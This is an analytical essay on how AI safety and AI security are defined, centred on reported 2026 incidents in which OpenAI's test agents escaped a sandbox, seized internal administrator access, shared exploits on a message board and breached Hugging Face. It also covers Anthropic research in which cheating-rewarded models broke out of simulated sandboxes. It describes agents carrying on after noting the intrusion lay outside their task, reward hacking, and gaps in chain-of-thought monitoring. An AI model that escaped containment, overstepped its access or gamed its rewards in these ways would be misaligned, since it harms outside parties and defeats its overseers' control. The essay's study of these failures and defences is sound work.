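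Training provides better evidence for the alignment reading. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

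Anthropic tested the connection by deliberately training a large model in 80 environments that rewarded cheating. The researchers then put the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents, with another language model simulating the computers. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

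This is good evidence that rewarding an agent for small cheats can make it willing to commit much larger ones. It doesn't prove that such rewards caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says cheating in training was probably not the only cause.

### A failure to take precautions

Narayanan and Kapoor report that security practitioners mostly blamed the companies for failing to take basic precautions and didn't think AI had reached a new milestone in hacking. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, offers some support from the trade press. It concentrates on gaps in monitoring and governance.

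OpenAI's own chronology gives the critics plenty to work with.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
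| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI closed the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, for signs of trouble. The company was using it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate may be generous because the company improved the monitor after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June someone had looked at one and let the test continue.

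Saxe, who represents the security reading, was a contractor for DARPA and the National Security Agency before he started Meta's team for testing models' hacking abilities. He told ChinaTalk that basic, known practices, particularly better sandboxes and people watching for misbehaviour, would have stopped the incidents. He blamed a culture like a graduate student laboratory's, in which staff work sixty-hour weeks and race to release models. He said he couldn't speak directly to what had happened inside the other companies.

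But Saxe fits the description less neatly than Christiano does. He counted himself among the people who had been around AI safety for a long time and weren't surprised by the attack. He also said that the basic precautions that keep such systems safe today won't be enough in a year. Developers need to run thousands of agents at once on increasingly realistic tasks, which require access to outside software.

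"Basic precautions" also describes some parts of the failure better than others. Letting tests resume after agents had taken over an internal service was a mistake that an ordinary security team could have avoided. The escape itself depended partly on previously unknown software weaknesses, which no checklist would have listed, in a sandbox that OpenAI says it had tested. A second layer of defence, a standard security recommendation, might still have contained the agents.

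### Narayanan and Kapoor's compromise

Narayanan and Kapoor try to reconcile the two readings by focusing on AI control, meaning measures outside a model that limit or stop what it does, rather than training the model to behave. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI failed to use known methods and that this was primarily a security problem, but they also agree with safety researchers that these methods will have to improve as agents do, because thirty-year-old security techniques won't be enough. They would direct additional funding to control rather than alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

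The compromise is sensible, though it leans towards security, as its authors acknowledge. It works best for the July attack, where known controls could have made up for bad training. It is less convincing for an agent that recognises the controls and looks for ways around them, because how well the agent was trained then affects how much the controls have to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly hacking abilities could improve.

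Their picture of two opposing camps is somewhat too simple. OpenAI and Anthropic each blamed both alignment and security. Saxe shares much of the safety community's concern about the future, and Christiano, according to Wiblin's summary, wants better security as well as better training. Two people and a couple of trade articles can't represent two fields, but judging by these sources, the main disagreement is about priorities and how much worse things will get. Neither side argues that the other's subject is irrelevant.

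### When the system is the intruder

The older division between accidents and attackers doesn't fit the July case, because a badly designed system did what security researchers expected of a human intruder. It looked for weaknesses, tried something else when a defence stopped it, and used each success to get further in.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. On that account, the event resembles the accidents in the 2016 safety agenda. For Hugging Face it was an intrusion, and the company's staff had to respond as they would to any other. It compromised the company's credentials even if the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune.

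Safety researchers had foreseen a version of the 2026 incidents, in which agents pursuing a score accessed computers belonging to others. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, gave the example of an agent that hacks the program computing its reward.

The mathematics of rare faults changes as well. Suppose an agent working alone has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, and a developer runs 20,000 agents. These numbers are invented, although METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The chance that at least one gets out is

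$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000}\approx 0.86$$

If the agents are isolated, about two will escape on average. If they share a message board, the first to escape can tell the others, and the number of escapes depends on how many read the message. An engineer who estimated the risk from single agents would have treated escape as a rare accident. When agents share discoveries, the situation is much closer to the worst case that security researchers plan for, even though no person is attacking.

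Developers therefore have to include their own models in the threat model. In a roadmap on Anthropic's website in June 2026, "security" meant preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models, while "alignment" covered keeping the models from causing harm on their own. By the end of August, the company listed its models hacking their way out of its systems as a security risk, alongside theft. Some researchers now plan for a model that may work against its operators.

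Even the word "accident" is now used more broadly. Christiano compared stopping the AI systems responsible to a private citizen trying to stop the US military, then told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident".

### How the companies reorganised

In its August post, Anthropic attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The security failure was that a partner company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not need to break out. The alignment problems were that the models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic admits that the tests made this worse, because it had told the models they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target also shared its name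 with a real website.

The company paused tests of hacking ability, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It added software that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to confirm beforehand that a sandbox is sealed and that every task has a solution. The request to check for solutions comes from alignment research as much as from security, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

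Anthropic began its largest reorganisation in April, before the incidents, temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. The effort did not cover tests run by other companies, where the July incidents occurred.

OpenAI's changes are harder to interpret because several had other causes. On 11 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* relayed a report that the safety teams would answer to a new vice president of research and safety. In August, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and had given subjects such as biology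 and hacking to separate senior staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

The changes OpenAI does attribute to the attack bring safety and security work closer together. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools. Serious alerts go to both researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In May, by contrast, one team had seen the warning signs, but the leaders who later needed them had not understood what they meant.

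In October, Aleksander Madry, who had once led OpenAI's preparedness team, returned to the company to work on safety with its chief scientist. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI progress had entered a different phase since he left in May.

Around the start of that month, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three called this a pretext and said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right.

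The dispute does involve a conflict between the two fields' habits. Safety researchers want outsiders to examine how a model misbehaved, while security teams want to keep weaknesses in their defences private. After an attack like the one in July, the same transcripts show both the model's misbehaviour and the weaknesses in the defences.

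## Proposed definitions and how they handle hard cases

Researchers have proposed several definitions of AI safety and AI security since 2023. Some separate the two fields, while others make one part of the other. Whether the attack on Hugging Face was a safety failure, a security failure or both depends on which definitions one uses.

### Intent or direction of harm

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intentional. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem in this sense consists of an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a weakness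 the adversary can exploit.

Their best argument is that the cause of a risk determines which tools work against it. A carmaker worried about sudden downpours needs to improve its cars' perception in rare conditions, while one worried about hackers faking GPS signals or disabling the brakes needs defences against attackers. Similarly, a regulator could require pre-release testing to address accidents, and cybersecurity standards and incident response plans to address attacks.

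The definitions don't cover people who misuse a system without attacking it. Suppose an unprotected chatbot writes a hundred convincing emails for a fraudster. This is neither a safety failure, because the harm is intended, nor a security failure, because the chatbot's data, algorithms and operations are intact. Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse under security elsewhere in their paper, so they probably meant to include it. Adding it to the definition would extend security beyond the protection of AI systems.

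Another definition depends on the direction of the harm. Khlaaf (2023) uses this distinction, which comes from engineering, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper published by the computer security company Trail of Bits. Safety work stops a system from harming its surroundings, and security work stops the surroundings from harming the system. By this test, the fraudster's emails are a safety problem because the harm goes outward from the system.

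Khlaaf also separates alignment from both. She regards it as a type of system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy somebody's intent. A system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. For example, a self-driving taxi designed to keep up with traffic might do so in thick fog, endangering everyone nearby. She argues that developers who equate safety with alignment can avoid the harder work of assessing what harm their system might do.

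An alignment researcher could reply that the taxi's makers never wanted it to hit anyone, so the taxi isn't aligned with what they want. The 2016 safety agenda treated side effects this way. The disagreement depends partly on whether "intent" means the written requirement or everything the makers care about. But even in the wider sense, alignment with the makers doesn't protect people whose interests the makers ignore, so Khlaaf is right that it can't replace a safety assessment.

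Qi and colleagues also use the direction of harm, as one of four dimensions for comparing the fields. The other three are the threat model, the framing of the problem (average or worst-case loss), and governance, which includes legal liability. Safety and security traditionally differ on all four. But a single event may look like a safety problem on one dimension and a security problem on another, and the framework has no rule for combining the answers. Qi and colleagues offer the framework as common ground for people who disagree about definitions, and ask that policy name both safety and security as aims regardless of the definitions people prefer.

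### Which term contains the other

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit, treats safety as a broader term than security. It groups risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. According to Lin and colleagues, it defines safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", but limits security to withstanding technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

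A minister preparing for both AI-assisted weapons and faulty medical advice has good reason to want them in one assessment. The broad use of "safety" also has some official backing, since governments at Bletchley had already listed misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the safety risks of the most advanced AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

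The drawback of a broad term is that what it covers can change while the term stays the same. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, but kept "safety" in the report's title. The secretariat that helped produce this "safety" report included staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

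Thacker (2023), in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, treats security as the wider term that includes alignment and safety. He defines alignment as "Prevent AI from killing us" and safety as stopping AI from saying harmful things, such as racist remarks or instructions for making bombs. He also proposes three narrower kinds of security: for applications built on AI, for models (against theft, poisoning and compromised suppliers), and for the software projects used to build AI systems.

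He argues on practical grounds that if nobody knows what "AI security" means, learners can't find the right material, applicants can't tell what a job involves, and people argue because they use the same words differently. That is a good reason for the narrower terms, but it doesn't explain why security should be the overarching one. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had put most of the same topics under safety two years earlier, and a job advert for "model security" would be equally clear under either scheme.

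Practical guides have also differed on how safety relates to security. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) lists security as one property of a safe system, alongside others such as robustness and reliability. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has a single heading, "safety and security", under which it assesses accidental injury separately from manipulation of the system's data. An assessor using it has to check for both risks but doesn't need to decide whether safety contains security or the reverse.

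### Five cases

Five cases show where the proposals differ:

- **Worn sign:** a self-driving car misreads a stop sign because the paint has worn off.
- **Sticker:** the same car misreads a stop sign because somebody put a sticker on it to fool the car.
- **Useless jailbreak:** a user gets past a chatbot's safety training and asks how to build a bomb, but the answer is too vague to help anyone.
- **Provoked abuse:** a curious user, who means no harm, gets a chatbot to make abusive remarks.
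- **Break-in:** an AI agent breaks into another company's system during a test, without being told to.

The proposals don't discuss all five cases, so most of the entries below come from applying each definition as written.

| Case | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Thacker | Khlaaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn sign | Safety | Safety | Safety: malfunction | No answer | Safety |
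| Sticker | Security | Both | Safety: malfunction or malicious use | Security, on a loose reading | Both |
| Useless jailbreak | Security | Security | Safety: category depends on the user's aim | Unclear | Alignment, arguably security |
| Provoked abuse | Either | Safety, but a grey area | Safety: malfunction | Safety, as part of security | Safety and alignment |
| Break-in | Safety, unless the agent's own intent counts | Safety for the developer, security for the victim | Safety: malfunction | No answer | Safety for the developer, security for the victim |

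Every entry for Bengio and colleagues begins with "safety" because their term covers everything in the table, so the useful information is in the category that follows. Their report deals only with general-purpose AI, so applying its categories to a self-driving car takes them beyond their intended scope.

**The worn sign** is the easiest case. Thacker's scheme doesn't cover it because his definition of safety concerns what an AI says, and the error here is something a car does, driving through a junction. He was writing mainly about language models and promised to revise his terms if usage changed, so he could add an entry for it.

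Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first International AI Safety Report, objects to describing harm as unintended when the malfunction was foreseeable. The same objection can be made about the worn road sign, since every sign wears out eventually and a carmaker should expect it. Lin and colleagues could answer that they use "unintended" only to separate accidents from attacks, and that an accident can still be somebody's fault.

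Khlaaf has a more practical way to deal with foreseeable failures. She wants developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. If a car's domain includes roads with worn signs, its maker has to show that the car can handle them. If the domain doesn't include them, somebody has to keep the car off those roads. She argues that general-purpose models are hard to assess because nobody has set such limits for them.

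Qi and colleagues deliberately classify **the sticker** as both a security problem and a safety problem. The attacker first defeats a security property of the car, and the resulting crash is a harm that safety work aims to prevent. Khlaaf reaches a similar result by treating a security threat as one type of hazard (a condition that can lead to harm), so a single safety assessment can include it.

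Lin and colleagues classify the attack as security, but they describe a crash caused by a hijacker as a "safety failure". That conflicts with their definition, because the hijacker intended the crash. They could say that only the carmaker's intent matters, but then every successful attack that hurts somebody would be a safety failure, and intent would no longer separate the fields.

Intent is also hard to establish from the evidence. A music fan might put a band's sticker in the same place for decoration. The camera would record the same image and the same repair would work, but the event would count as a safety problem instead of a security one. Lin and colleagues could fairly reply that their definitions are meant for planning, when a carmaker can prepare for both vandals and fans, but that doesn't help an investigator who has only the photograph.

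**The useless jailbreak** produces the sharpest disagreement. Qi and colleagues count it as a security failure because the attacker has broken the guardrail, whatever the answer is worth. Khlaaf would have more trouble finding a safety failure. She measures the risk of a hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability}\times\text{severity}$$

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to give bomb-making instructions on half of all attempts, and risk is that success rate multiplied by the severity of the harm from each success, which assessors rate from 0 to 100. If the instructions are useless, the severity is 0 and so is the risk. If the company then puts the same guardrail on a model that does know how to build a bomb, and the assessors rate the severity at 80, the risk rises to 0.5 × 80 = 40, although the guardrail is no weaker. Testing the guardrail separately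 would have exposed its weakness while the instructions were still useless.

That is a good reason to study harmless jailbreaks, but it doesn't settle how much effort they deserve. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 workshop talk, argues in its abstract that research on the worst-case attacker takes up "a disproportionate part of the literature" and that too little thought goes into whether the jailbreaks matter for real safety problems. Many attacks on image classifiers needed mathematical optimisation, but people can write a jailbreak in ordinary language, so the most technically advanced attack may not be the most worrying.

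Khlaaf would call the jailbroken chatbot a failure of alignment, since its developers wanted it to refuse. It is less clear whether she would also call it a security failure. She argues that most "red teaming" of language models tests safety rather than security, because the testers look for harmful outputs. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. A tester who extracts useless text has found no serious harm and learned little about how well the company would respond to an attack.

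**Provoked abuse** is difficult for any definition based on intent, because the user meant to make the chatbot misbehave but didn't mean to hurt anyone. Lin and colleagues describe an adversary as someone who seeks to cause harm, disrupt operations or achieve "unauthorized objectives", which could include satisfying one's curiosity. But they also count harm during foreseeable, non-hostile use as a safety matter, and people teasing a chatbot is easy to foresee. They would need to specify whether an adversary has to be hostile.

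The direction of harm gives a clearer answer here. Abusive text affects whoever reads it, so preventing it is safety work regardless of why the user asked for it. Qi and colleagues still call such cases a grey area because they also consider the threat model. Developers need to know how hard people will try, since a filter that stops a casual user may not stop someone who keeps trying for a week.

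In the 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, which excludes the curious user. They define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer *or* user intended. The chatbot did what the user wanted but not what the developer intended, so it malfunctioned only from the developer's point of view.

**The break-in** can be classified differently depending on whose intent counts. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all people or groups of people: hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. They place misaligned objectives under safety. On that reading, the July attack was a safety failure because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Yet many of the agents had written that the attack was outside their task and carried on. If an agent's aim can count as an intention, the attack was deliberate.

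Lin and colleagues could limit intent to human beings, which would avoid the question of whether software can intend anything. But if software then broke into a company's systems without any human intending it, the intrusion would count as having no attacker, however long and skilful it was.

Defining the fields by direction of harm handles this case better. The break-in was a safety problem for OpenAI, because its system harmed others, and a security problem for Hugging Face, because others harmed its systems. Khlaaf's wording fits especially well because she says the threats security deals with are *often* adversarial, so the intruder needn't be malicious. Qi and colleagues' phrase "malicious external actors" fits less well, because the intruder was an agent trying to pass a test.

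The 2026 glossary has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues define hacking as exploiting weaknesses to gain unauthorised access, and a cyberattack as a *malicious* attempt to gain access. By these definitions, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but whether they carried out a cyberattack depends on whether a program can be malicious.

Even the direction of harm is sometimes unclear, because it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Before they reached Hugging Face, the agents took over a service inside OpenAI. If the system is the model, it harmed its surroundings, which is a safety failure. If the system is OpenAI's whole testing setup, one part attacked another and the harm did not cross the boundary. Dobbe argues that safety can only be understood for a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it, and that a reliable model is not the same as a safe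 system. That is sound engineering advice, but fewer events count as coming from outside when the system is defined more broadly.

### The cost of blurred terms

The treaty misunderstanding that Qi and colleagues describe could also arise over domestic rules, if researchers assume that "AI safety" covers attackers and officials don't. The National Science Foundation at least told applicants that it excluded attackers. A rule that doesn't mention attackers is more dangerous, because people may not notice the disagreement.

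A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise text or images made by AI. It can work well when people have no reason to remove it, which makes it useful for keeping the public informed. But someone determined to deceive can remove it from a text by rewording the text without changing its meaning. Qi and colleagues warn that lawmakers may write a rule suited to informing the public and expect it to stop deliberate deception.

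The distinction could also affect legal liability. Qi and colleagues consider how this might work in the United States, where the law on AI is unsettled. A company that releases a model with no safeguards could be liable if the model fails and causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's attack broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also point out that the industry has no agreed standard for stopping such attacks. Companies would then have a financial reason to describe failures as attacks, and a court would need to ask whether a reasonable developer should have expected the attack.

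Borrowed terms can also give false reassurance. Khlaaf argues that established safety and security terms imply a certain rigour, so a company that uses them without doing the corresponding work misleads its customers. An international standard defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which requires somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, in defence, AI technologists have used a looser definition and the lack of an agreed limit on tolerable risk to promote frameworks that depart from established military standards.

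"Security" is also ambiguous. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists three meanings: protecting AI systems from manipulation, using AI to attack or defend computers, and stopping other countries from stealing leading companies' models. It mainly warns that money and attention will go to preventing theft while the systems remain easy to manipulate. The post is a weak source, since it names no author and carries the forum's automated rejection notice for machine-written text. But all three meanings are in use, and a grant for "AI security" could be for any of them.

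Qi and colleagues recommend that laws and funding calls name both aims, which would prevent many of these misunderstandings without requiring anyone to agree on definitions. It would help less with liability, where a court has to decide what happened in a particular case, or with the word "security", which has several meanings.

### The cost of a firm line

The main argument against a firm line between safety and security is that accidents and attacks often result from the same weakness. A self-driving car that recognizes stop signs by a few details may miss a sign when those details wear off or when somebody covers them with stickers. If one team studies wear and another studies stickers, neither may ask why the car relies on so few details.

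Separate teams can also underestimate the total risk. Suppose a regulator will accept ten misread signs per million. The safety team finds seven caused by wear, the security team estimates six caused by stickers, and each reports that its own figure is within the limit, but the total of thirteen exceeds it. The sticker figure would be less reliable because attackers change their behaviour, but leaving it out would be worse. Khlaaf's method of counting threats as hazards in one assessment would show that the total is over the limit.

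Researchers who accept the distinction between safety and security don't always organise their work by it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions but groups its topics by the defences they share. It puts safety with robustness because limits on what an agent may do and training for unfamiliar conditions help with both. It puts security with privacy because both depend on access rules, encryption and monitoring. Its definition of robustness includes resistance to adversarial interference, so some protection against deliberate attack is grouped with safety.

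Safety flaws can also become security weaknesses. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit a model's predictable biases to spread disinformation, and that fixing one flaw may create another. Of the proposals in this section, theirs draws the firmest line between safety and security, yet they want mixed teams to design for both from the start. Their definitions are therefore compatible with joint work, although the definitions alone might lead a manager to set up separate departments.

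Fixing one failure may not fix another with the same cause. Adversarial training can make a model perform worse when there is no attacker, so a car trained to ignore stickers might become worse at reading worn signs. A team that tests only with stickers would report an improvement, and a different team would record the new accidents.

Other repairs should help with both wear and stickers, such as having the car compare what its camera sees with a map of known stop signs. But the carmaker then has to stop hackers from altering the map, and data on worn signs won't help with that.
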